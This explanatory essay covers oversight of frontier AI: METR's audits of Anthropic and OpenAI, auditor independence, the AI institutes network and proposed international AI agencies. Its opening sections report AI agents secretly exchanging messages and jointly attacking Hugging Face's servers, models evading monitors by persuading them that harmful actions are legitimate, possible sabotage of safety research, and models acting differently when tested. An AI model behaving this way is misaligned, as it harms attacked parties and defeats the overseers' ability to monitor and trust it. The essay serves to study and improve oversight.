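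METR's reviewers agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low, but not with much of its reasoning. They attributed the low risk mainly to the limits of the models' capabilities, not to safeguards or alignment training, according to a Japanese news report (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). They doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a higher risk. For example, Anthropic used a benchmark of covert abilities to estimate whether a model could evade its internal monitoring. The benchmark missed some obvious tricks, such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action was legitimate, and models have since used such tricks in real incidents.

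METR had also read a private version of the report, which contained examples of worrying behaviour and of how the monitoring had responded. After seeing them, the reviewers thought the monitoring was weaker, and models more likely to sabotage safety research, than the public version suggested. They recommended that Anthropic publish four of the withheld items. Someone who read only the public report would have been more reassured than METR was, which is a good argument for having an auditor.

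Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on Anthropic's internal report and called the review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have redacted any part of it or stopped its publication, but did neither, and METR changed no conclusions before publishing. This counts in Anthropic's favour, although an author who knows a company has a veto may soften a draft before the company reads it.

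METR had much deeper access for two further assessments, which it published on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from models in use in July were low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it described the missing evidence as far as it could.

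METR therefore learned more in November than in October, but the public could check less of its reasoning, so readers who don't want to rely on Anthropic's assessment of the risk have to trust METR's.

### Six days at OpenAI

After its agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to work at its offices. The researchers planned to stay two days, but according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they warned in two successive drafts that their data had gaps, and OpenAI asked them back twice to fill the gaps. After six days, they had seen about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and thought, up from roughly 285, and had spoken in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

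The investigators found that agents meant to work separately had found a way to exchange messages, and that hundreds of them then joined the attack. But OpenAI had agreed to a narrow set of questions, so the investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went or whether the planned remedies were any good. They also could not run the model mainly responsible, which OpenAI had closed to its own researchers too. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has since called for independent investigators to lead or review inquiries into the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models and analyse their training data.

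The investigators published their findings on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own account (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI could redact any non-public information and limited them to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that their assessment informed the company's own analysis. METR had not seen OpenAI's account before publication and did not check its claims, although a hurried reader could easily conclude that METR had vouched for it.

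The records were far too long for three people to read, so they had AI agents do much of the analysis. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, although copies of it had taken part in the attack. They noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. A competitor's model would have had less in common with those agents, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system process its confidential records.

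METR acknowledges in a footnote that its work relies on good relationships with companies. Its investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. Other auditors in METR's position presumably face the same pressure.

### What an auditor depends on

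METR took no payment from OpenAI, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to the company's models for the investigation. Anthropic directly pays another of its evaluators, the consultancy Accenture. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to 春夏冬. Anthropic says that in the long run a pooled fund or the government should pay for evaluators, but neither source of money exists yet. Accenture is big enough to survive without Anthropic, but its employees on the contract may feel less secure.

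Auditors that take no fee still need the company to give them access. Under the terms Anthropic announced in October, six METR staff have company computers and desks, and can see most internal information except customer data, privileged legal advice and the design of the models. Anthropic can no longer veto what this team publishes, but it can require METR to remove certain kinds of information and has the final say on what falls under them. METR may say publicly what access it actually had.

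Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside the largest banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can end METR's role at any time, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiner. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for financial auditors.

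Gyges is right that Anthropic can end the work, but goes too far in calling METR no meaningful check. In May, METR (2026) published its view that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and Anthropic later gave METR more access. A captured auditor would probably not have published that review, or the critical one in October. Nobody has yet seen how a developer reacts when an auditor's finding threatens the launch of an important product.

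An auditor that works for several developers also becomes a target for thieves. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. In March attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense, and in May others probed its systems for a way in. METR (2026) believes that the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but called both incidents near misses. If one developer's secrets leaked through an auditor, the others would have good reason to deny it access.

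### When a lenient report pays

Suppose an auditing firm finds a serious fault in a client's safeguards. The firm expects to earn $10 million in profit from the client over the next five years. If the firm reports the fault, there is a 50 per cent chance that the client will hire another auditor, so reporting it has an expected cost of $5 million.

If the audit firm leaves the fault out of its report, it keeps the client. But there is a 5 per cent chance that the fault will cause a public disaster that people trace back to the audit, and the firm would then lose the rest of its business, worth $60 million. Leaving the fault out therefore has an expected cost of $3 million, which is $2 million less than the cost of reporting it.

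The audit firm does better by reporting the fault than by hiding it once the chance of exposure rises above about 8 per cent. An inspector who rechecked some of the firm's audits could raise the chance that far without waiting for a disaster. Preventing the client from choosing its auditor would also work, because the firm would then lose nothing by reporting the fault.

Esther Duflo and colleagues tested these remedies together in Gujarat, India, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Factories there normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors became 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Rechecking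 would probably work less well for AI, because judging an AI company's monitoring is much harder than measuring smoke, but a central pool could pay for AI audits in the same way.

### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron. In 2000 Enron paid it about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, including consulting. In February 2001 senior partners at Andersen discussed whether to drop Enron because of its risky accounting. They kept it as a client. Annual fees could reach $100 million, according to a memo of the meeting. Carl Bass, an expert inside Andersen, had objected to some of Enron's accounting. Enron complained about him, and a few weeks after the meeting Andersen removed him from work on Enron.

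Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, after admitting that it had overstated several years' profits by nearly $600 million. Houston staff at its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had shredded Enron documents as federal scrutiny of the company increased. Prosecutors charged Andersen with obstructing justice in March 2002, many clients left, and by the end of August it had stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned Andersen's conviction in 2005, but little of the firm remained by then.

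Andersen as a firm had good reason to audit Enron strictly, since Enron's fees were well under 1 per cent of the firm's worldwide revenue and its whole reputation was at stake. The partner in charge of the audit had less reason to be strict, because he had built his career on that one client, while the risk to Andersen's name fell on tens of thousands of colleagues. An AI auditor with many clients could have the same problem if it pays its staff according to how much business each client brings.

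Large accounting firms reviewed one another's work, and Deloitte gave Andersen a favourable review around the turn of 2002, just after Enron's bankruptcy. Firms that expected their competitors to review them had little reason to review those competitors harshly.

### The board that inspects auditors

In July 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to replace this system. The SEC appoints its five members, no more than two of whom may be accountants. The board inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and it can fine a firm or revoke the registration it needs to audit public companies. Its money comes mostly from a levy on public companies and brokers, so an audit firm can't punish the board by withholding fees.

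Inspections seem to have helped. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States according to whether the auditors' governments let the board's inspectors in. Auditors open to inspection were more willing to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. In *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2020), Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett found that investors reacted more strongly to surprises in a company's profits after the inspections began, as they would if they trusted the figures more.

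But inspections have not made bad audits rare. In 2023 the board found that auditors had gathered too little evidence for their opinion in 46 per cent of the audits it inspected. Inspectors choose many audits because they are risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Congress forbade the board to publish its criticisms of a firm's quality controls if the firm fixes the problems within a year, which keeps some of the most useful findings from investors.

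Job changes caused trouble at the board too. From 2015, KPMG, one of the four remaining big firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, with help from former board staff it had hired and an employee still at the board. KPMG's partners used the lists to tidy up their files before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 the firm agreed to pay the SEC $50 million, a penalty that also covered cheating by its staff in training exams. An AI auditor that knew which of its reports an inspector would recheck could tidy up its files in the same way.

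Beckstead and Watts, a small Nevada accounting firm, began the dispute over who could remove the board's members after the board had inspected and criticised it. The SEC could remove a member only for good reason, such as abuse of authority, and the president could dismiss SEC commissioners only for good reason. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that these two layers of protection left the president with too little control. It struck down the protection for board members but let the board continue, so the SEC can now remove them at will.

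The SEC has used its power over the board under presidents of both parties. In 2017, under Chair Jay Clayton, now President Trump's AI czar, it appointed five new members at once. In 2021, after President Biden took office, it dismissed the board's chair over the objections of the SEC's two Republican commissioners. Each board member knows that a new SEC majority can remove them, though neither change shows that anyone interfered with an inspection.

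### Who could withdraw an AI auditor's licence

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments license private regulators and require developers to buy oversight from one of them. The government would set targets, and the regulators would compete to find the best way to achieve them. If a regulator let its clients miss the targets, the government could suspend or withdraw its licence.

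Governments can best judge private regulators by their results where failures are frequent enough to count. A government could compare two private regulators of self-driving cars by the number of crashes among their clients. It could not make this comparison for catastrophes that have never happened, so a regulator that was too lenient might look as good as a strict one for years. The government might also hesitate to close a regulator if few others could take over its clients. In 2005, American prosecutors settled with KPMG for selling illegal tax shelters instead of putting it on trial, and many observers thought they feared reducing the four big accounting firms to three.

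Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license independent verification organisations and would presumably also decide whether to withdraw their licences. The Under Secretary would ultimately answer to the president, so a White House that disliked an audit could threaten the auditor without acting against the developer. General administrative law offers some protection, since an agency must normally give a licence holder written notice and a chance to correct its conduct before withdrawing the licence. But if the Under Secretary withdrew a licence for bad work, the bill's secrecy rule for assessment reports would stop outsiders from checking whether the work had been bad.

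Under Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, a favourable report from a verification organisation could allow a developer to launch a product, so developers would have a strong incentive to look for the most lenient organisation on the list. The earlier Great American AI Act would have put less pressure on auditors because their advice was not binding.

Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme for AI auditors and, above it, a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. The government would give final approval to its standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also recommend cooling-off periods for staff who move between auditors and developers, and standard contracts to stop companies shopping for a friendly auditor. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR. They know the work better than almost anyone, but if such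 organisations ran the accreditation programme, the result could resemble the old peer reviews.

The 2010 ruling makes such a board hard to protect. If the board counts as part of the government, as the PCAOB did, the agency that supervises it will probably be able to remove its members at will. If it is truly private, an auditor that loses its accreditation could argue, as Alpine Securities did against FINRA, that a private body may not put it out of business before a government agency has reviewed the decision. Congress could address both problems by requiring the board to publish its reasons whenever it withdraws accreditation and by letting the auditor appeal to a court before the withdrawal takes effect. In the meantime, the board could stop the auditor from taking on new clients.

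## The network of AI institutes and the law of cross-border regulation

Private auditors need agreed ways of testing a model, and a network of government bodies now provides some of them. In July 2026 its ten members, including UK AISI and the American testing centre, published their first joint guidance for outside evaluators. The network is not based on a treaty and cannot give orders. But its methods could affect which models pass an audit, even in countries that did not help write them.

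### Ten members and a new name

Governments agreed to create the network at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and it first met in San Francisco that November. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Their powers and funding differ. In 2024 the Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained* noted that only the EU's AI Office had regulatory powers. Britain had secured £100 million for its institute, while Canada had budgeted 50 million Canadian dollars over five years.

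Members have run some joint tests, mainly to check whether their methods give the same results. Around the time of the first meeting, British, American and Singaporean staff tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download, on academic knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. In later exercises, members compared models' safeguards in ten languages and tested AI agents.

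In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) highlighted the omission. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and announced that Britain would coordinate the network. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names. The new name describes the work fairly, but makes it harder to complain if the network measures a danger and doesn't warn anyone about it.

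The following February, members published a list of points they agreed on and another of open questions. They issued guidance in July, after a second meeting in Seoul, and plan to cover AI agents next.

### How advice becomes a rule

NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) covers only automated tests, in which software (often another language model) grades a model's answers. It leaves out tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and the interpretation of results. Much of its advice is standard statistical practice. For example, evaluators should typically set aside 20 to 30 per cent of the questions for the final test and adjust their prompts using only the rest, because tuning prompts on the final questions would make the model look better than it is.

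But some technical choices have political consequences. Suppose a model solves 30 per cent of a set of hacking problems with ordinary prompts, and 60 per cent after testers spend a week improving the prompts. If the law restricts models that score above 50 per cent, it restricts this one only if the testers do that extra work. Evaluators call this work capability elicitation, and NAAIMES advises them to fit it to the purpose of the test and record every change they make.

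Advice like this can become binding, or nearly so, in several ways. A regulator can rely on it when applying a law. The EU's code of practice calls for valid and reproducible evaluations, and an AI Office official judging whether a developer's tests met that standard could reasonably consult guidance from a network the office belongs to. In the United States, the FRONTIER Act proposes an Under Secretary who could require auditors to follow the guidance as a condition of their licence.

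Customers can have a similar effect without any law. If large hospitals bought only models tested by the network's methods, a developer that refused such tests would lose those sales. Auditors also have their own reasons to use these methods. An auditor accused of missing a serious fault would find it easier to defend itself if it had followed the advice of ten governments than if it had used a better but unfamiliar method.

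Known uptake of the guidance is modest so far. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, passed it on to Australian evaluators. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, uses it as a reference point, but neither document makes it compulsory.

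### Global administrative law

Lawyers were worrying about this kind of influence long before AI institutes existed. Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart (2005), in *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law*, argued that many international bodies behave like government agencies. They write general rules and decide individual cases, but often without the hearings, published reasons and appeals that people expect from an agency at home. Global administrative law is their name for the principles and procedures that could make these bodies accountable. They distinguished five types of body, and most have a counterpart in AI:

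| Type | Example from outside AI | Closest AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Formal international organisation | UN Security Council and its sanctions committees | None yet, though several people have proposed an agency |
| Network of national officials | Basel Committee on Banking Supervision | The institutes' network |
| National regulators acting under an international scheme | Environmental agencies that carry out a climate treaty | A member institute or the AI Office, when it applies the network's methods |
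| Mixed public and private body | Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets food standards | European standards committees, when they write standards to support the AI Act |
| Private body | International Organization for Standardization (ISO) | The AI subcommittee that ISO shares with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) |

The European committees could also go in the last row. The main ones, CEN and CENELEC, are private associations, and many of the experts who draft their standards work for companies. But the European Commission asked them to write standards for the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, and the Act presumes that a company following an officially recognised standard complies with the rule it covers. Delays in writing these standards were one reason the EU postponed the rules. In 2024, in a case about toy safety, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public,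 who had generally had to buy such standards, must have access to them because they form part of EU law.

ISO and IEC are further from government, although some of their national member bodies are public. In 2023 they published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI, and customers can ask suppliers for a certificate of compliance. China takes part in ISO and IEC's work but does not belong to the institutes' network. Kore and Dhawan, in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, relay a suggestion that like-minded countries could develop some standards more effectively through the network. This might well be quicker, but it would move decisions from bodies with broad membership and formal voting to a network of ten members.

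Kingsbury and colleagues look for four main duties in the practice of such bodies:

- **Transparency:** the body publishes its decisions and the documents behind them.
- **Participation:** it hears the people affected before it decides. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeal body faulted the United States for restricting shrimp imports without giving the exporting countries a formal opportunity to be heard.
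- **Reasons:** it explains its decisions and answers the main arguments against them. Under international anti-doping rules, for instance, an athlete must get a written explanation of a penalty.
- **Review:** somebody independent can reconsider the decision. The athlete can appeal to the Court of Arbitration for Sport.

Bodies seldom accept these duties without pressure. The UN Security Council had ordered states to freeze the assets of three Swedish citizens of Somali descent. The three complained to a European court that the council had listed them by mistake and without a fair procedure. The council's sanctions committee then took two of them off the list and created a way to ask for removal, but a listed person had to find a government willing to make the request.

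These duties are law only in a loose sense, because treaties rarely set them out for international bodies and no court enforces them generally. Kingsbury and colleagues called the field embryonic. For the AI network, the duties are more useful as a list of questions than as legal claims.

### The bankers' club in Basel

The Basel Committee is the best precedent for the AI network because it is also a group of national officials with no power to make law. Central bankers and bank supervisors from the leading industrial countries set it up after the German bank Herstatt failed in 1974. Barr and Miller (2006), in *Global Administrative Law*, describe how the committee came to write rules for much of the world.

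In 1988 the Basel Committee agreed that banks should hold capital worth at least 8 per cent of their loans and other assets, weighted by risk. Capital is roughly the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors suffer. The members intended the agreement, known as Basel I, for their own internationally active banks, but then wrote it into national law and applied it to all their banks. More than 100 countries eventually adopted it.

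Many of those countries had little choice. The United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union expected a foreign bank's home country to meet the Basel standards, and the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank treated them as a sign of sound policy. A government could legally ignore Basel I, but its banks might then lose access to the markets they most wanted.

The committee had negotiated Basel I in closed meetings without public comment, and one commentator called the result a "fait accompli". Critics objected that central bankers, whom governments deliberately insulate from politics at home, were now making international rules as well. They also suspected that the largest banks influenced the committee, and complained that poorer countries had to follow rules that richer ones had written. Others thought that common rules removed a useful pressure on regulators, because a bank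 could no longer escape a bad regulator by moving.

The committee was much more open when it revised the agreement. It published a first draft of Basel II in June 1999 and received more than 200 comments. The second draft, published in January 2001, ran to 541 pages with its supporting papers. It drew 259 comments, which the committee put on its website. A third draft drew 187 comments in 2003. More than 350 banks in over 40 countries also took part in studies of how the new rules would affect them. The committee finished the revision in June 2004.

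The committee changed its drafts. For example, it lowered the capital that banks needed for loans to small businesses after many European banks and the German chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, objected. Barr and Miller could not tell how much of the change came from the comments and how much from the regulators' own discussions. On small-business loans, Schröder's objection probably had more influence than the comment letters.

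Nearly all the letters came from banks and other large institutions. In the 2001 round, only one came from a community group. But when American regulators consulted at home in 2003, more than 25 of the 125 responses came from community organisations, which worried about investment in poorer neighbourhoods. The regulators had asked for views on both the negotiations and how to apply the resulting agreement. Barr and Miller argue that the two consultations helped each other, because the committee's published drafts gave Americans something to respond to. American agencies also disagreed with one another in public, and Congress held hearings. The United States later delayed the agreement after a study suggested that it would reduce American banks' capital much more than expected.

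Basel II still had serious faults. It let large banks use their own risk estimates to calculate how much capital they needed, which seemed much less sensible after the 2008 financial crisis.

The Basel Committee has since grown to 45 members from 28 jurisdictions, according to the Polish financial regulator (KNF's *International organizations*). The committee's *Charter* now requires it to consult the public on every new standard, normally for 90 days, and to publish each response unless the sender asks for confidentiality. The charter provides no appeal to an outside body. The committee reports to a group of central bank governors and heads of supervision. Most of them are the bosses of the people who sit on the committee.

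The new procedures do not stop a powerful member from getting its way. In 2023 the Basel Committee consulted on rules for banks' disclosure of climate risks, and planned to use the responses to decide which parts would be mandatory. ESG Today's *Basel Committee Releases Voluntary Framework for Banks’ Disclosure of Climate Risks* reports that the committee made the whole framework voluntary after American pressure.

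### The four duties and the AI network

The AI network is fairly transparent about its conclusions. Its guidance is public, and UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists questions that members and AI companies could not settle, such as how flexible a template for test reports should be. But these documents do not show who drafted the guidance, which members wanted something different or how they resolved their disagreements.

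The network is weaker on participation. Companies and civil society groups attended the July meeting in Seoul, but attendance does not give them a right to comment on a draft. No open comment period appears in the guidance or in UK AISI's account of how members produced it. The nearest equivalent was a consultation by NIST, an American agency, which took public comments until 31 March 2026 on NIST AI 800-2, a draft that the guidance builds on. A consumer group in Nairobi could have commented, but only to NIST.

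NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that the American testing centre would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network and support practices that "reflect American values". Every government does this to some extent, but members of the Basel Committee at least undertake to promote global financial stability "and not solely national interests".

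The network explains its reasons better than many older bodies do. In its guidance, it usually says why a practice matters and acknowledges where the science is unsettled. For example, it warns that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and that nobody can rule this out just because the model hasn't mentioned being tested. But the network does not publicly reply to objections, which is hard to do without first inviting them.

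Publishing methods and reasons may also help less in AI than in banking. If a model adjusts its behaviour during a test, as Rost warns, a critic could read the whole test report and still not know whether the result was right.

The network's guidance is subject to almost no review. Suppose an auditor follows the guidance but uses a badly translated test, and a Kenyan hospital rejects a small company's Swahili chatbot as a result. The company can complain to the auditor or the hospital, but it has no evident way to make the network reconsider its advice, and a court would struggle to annul a document that binds nobody. MPs in London can question UK AISI and Congress can question the American centre, but no parliament can summon the network, and each institute could blame the other nine for any fault in the guidance.

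None of this is scandalous at present, because the network has not decided anything about a particular company, and testers can discuss statistical methods without a formal appeals process. Barr and Miller also warn that heavy procedures can drive officials into even less formal meetings. The duties should become stricter as the guidance gains influence, and advice on testing AI agents is likely to matter more than advice on grading multiple-choice answers.

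Basel I was already law in much of the world by the time the Basel Committee began to consult the public. The AI network can avoid that mistake by publishing its guidance on agents as a draft, taking comments for 90 days and answering the main ones. Legislators who want auditors to use the guidance should adopt a particular version after consulting their own public. If a law required auditors to follow the latest version, the ten institutes could change the auditors' duties without a vote in any parliament.

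### Slaughter's defence of networks

The American legal scholar Anne-Marie Slaughter has made the best-known case for government by network. Her essay *The Real New World Order* argued that networks of officials should reassure both conservatives who fear losing sovereignty to international institutions and liberals who fear that governments are losing the power to regulate. A chapter of her book *A New World Order* (2004) opens with a remark by Paul Martin, a former Canadian finance minister, that neither multinational companies nor international bureaucracies can replace the accountability of governments. In the book's conclusion, she hoped that networks could create a global rule of law without central institutions, provided that their officials had specific legal duties of their own.

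A good argument for the AI network over a free-standing international body is that its members answer to national governments. If a UK AISI official agrees to a foolish test, a minister in London must answer to Parliament. But the argument depends on each institute being accountable at home. The American centre has no statutory basis and has taken informal direction from the White House, while UK AISI kept a parliamentary committee waiting for almost two months. The network cannot be much more accountable than its member institutes, and people in countries outside it lack even that protection.

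The four duties do not fill the gap, because no world electorate can dismiss officials who ignore every comment they receive. An open consultation can make a rule look publicly accepted when a few governments and companies settled it among themselves. Kingsbury and colleagues saw this danger in their own project. They warned that treating global bodies as a form of administration could entrench Western ideas of law and those who already hold power, though they thought it could also give critics a clearer target.

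Basel gives some support to both views. Banks dominated the international consultation, which did not prevent a bad rule. But community groups used the American consultation to press regulators who had to appear before Congress. Consultation probably works best when it informs a national body that can impose consequences. Kingsbury and colleagues note that Congress has required American regulators to report before agreeing to the recommendations of international financial groups such as the Basel Committee. Congress and the British Parliament could ask the same of their AI institutes, and members could then object to a draft before it became final.

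That would not help countries outside the network. They could join, as many countries eventually joined the Basel Committee, but membership alone might not give them much influence. Kore and Dhawan report a concern that institutes from poorer countries will become token members unless they have enough money and technical staff. Kenya, for example, would struggle to challenge an American draft without staff who can rerun the tests.

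## A proposed international AI agency and the record of similar bodies

The network of AI institutes can only advise governments. People have proposed international agencies that could inspect data centres, shut a whole country out of the AI trade or halt the training of a model. A company could then lose its business because of officials nobody in its country had elected. No such agency exists yet, but states have given comparable powers to bodies that deal with nuclear material, chemical weapons and terrorism, and the record of those bodies is long enough to learn from.

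### Four proposals

The mildest proposal is a scientific panel that would gather evidence but give no orders. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an organisation that would certify countries whose regulators meet international standards. That year, OpenAI's leaders also called for an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons.

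The most powerful proposed body comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI built with today's methods to cause human extinction. Its researchers' paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligent AI, possibly for decades.

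| Proposal | Who votes | Who inspects | Who enforces | Who hears appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | The UN General Assembly appoints the members | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody, since it gives no orders |
| Certifier of regulators (Trager and colleagues) | A board, possibly with seats reserved for leading AI states | The organisation examines states; national regulators examine companies | Member states, by restricting trade | Unspecified; companies could try national courts |
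| Inspectorate like the IAEA | A board of governments | The agency's own staff | Member states or the UN Security Council | Arbitrators, for some disputes with states |
| Treaty body able to halt development (Scher and colleagues) | The United States and China, each with a veto | American and Chinese inspectors, and the body's staff | Member states, by force as a last resort | The United States and China |

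Under Trager and colleagues' plan, most companies would never deal with an international official. A certified country would refuse imports made with AI from uncertified countries, and might also refuse to sell them advanced chips. A company that makes safe software for scheduling hospital appointments could lose its foreign customers because its own government had not set up a proper regulator, and no change to the software would help. Trager and colleagues would reduce this problem by having the organisation inspect companies for governments that can't afford to do so.

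Market pressure of this kind works. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that combats money laundering, publishes lists of countries with weak controls. According to Trager and colleagues, 76 per cent of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012. An AI certifier could be just as effective without inspectors who could close anything, so whoever wrote its standards would have a lot of power.

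Scher and colleagues would ban any training run that uses more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, a limit that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already exceeded by early 2025. Runs above a hundredth of that limit would need permission. For example, a university in São Paulo planning a run between the two limits would have to open its code and data to the treaty's technical staff. American and Chinese inspectors would then have to approve the run in writing, on site, and either could refuse. Brazil could complain to the treaty's Executive Council, which would initially consist of the United States and China. The article on disputes gives the university no right to complain.

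Brazil would have little say in changing these rules. The Council could amend the treaty without the consent of other members. If waiting posed a security risk, the director-general of the technical body could immediately tighten the limits or widen the ban on research for thirty days. A country could leave with twelve months' notice, but only after giving up or disabling its large clusters of AI chips. Members could still attack it afterwards if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

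### Where the talks stand

Governments are a long way from adopting any of the stronger proposals. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that the United States and China held talks on AI in September 2026, while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. Days later, the two governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which describe the dialogue's purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits.

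The two sides were due to talk again by November. The incident channel may be hard for outsiders to scrutinise. If Beijing used it to accuse an American company of losing control of a model, the company might never learn what Beijing had said.

The UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel, over American opposition to its membership. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) describes the panel's first findings, published on 1 July. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and one of the panel's chairs, said that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. Governments, companies and civil society groups then attended the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a two-day meeting in Geneva.

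The panel has no authority over anyone, but governments have reason to want influence over its findings. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* argues that such panels need scientific freedom and enough political support for governments to use their work. The Dialogue has not produced agreement on anything stronger. In September, the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) noted that governments and companies still disagreed about the risks, the safeguards and who should set them. By November, new co-chairs were preparing a second Dialogue.

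China has founded its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai. On 16 July, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, names Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia among the members, but no Western country. The organisation's declared purpose is to promote cooperation and keep AI beneficial, safe and fair, which does not include inspecting data centres.

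A real inspectorate may be hard to build even if governments want one. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's diplomatic academy, told Lenta.ru that an AI version of the IAEA was unlikely because the technology's spread is hard to control (*Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили*, 2026).

### The nuclear inspectors

The IAEA is the model people mention most often for an international AI agency. Its board has 35 governments. Each outgoing board reserves seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and the full membership elects the rest. The board usually decides by majority, and no country has a veto. It also appoints the director general, with the full membership's approval. Members fund the agency, and the United States contributes about a quarter of its regular budget.

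The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to let the International Atomic Energy Agency check all their nuclear material. The five nuclear powers the treaty recognises admit inspectors only to civilian sites they choose to offer. An AI agency with similar rules would hardly inspect the world's leading developers, while thoroughly inspecting countries such as Brazil and Kenya.

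When the board finds that a country has broken its commitments, it can report the country to the UN Security Council, where the same five powers do have a veto. The board reported Iran in February 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. In 2011 the board reported Syria for failing to declare a nuclear reactor, but Russia and China opposed action and the Council did nothing. Trager and colleagues think this process is too political and too slow for AI.

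Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visited the sites that Iraq had declared and missed a secret nuclear weapons programme. The agency has since relied more on intelligence from its member states. Trager and colleagues describe the precautions that persuade governments to share it, such as showing it to only a few staff and punishing leaks. The agency has kept its own ability to check the intelligence it receives.

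In 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency received documents that seemed to show Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. Its experts established that they were forgeries, and its director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council so on 7 March. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq less than two weeks later. Exposing the false accusation did not enable the agency to restrain a powerful member that had already decided to invade.

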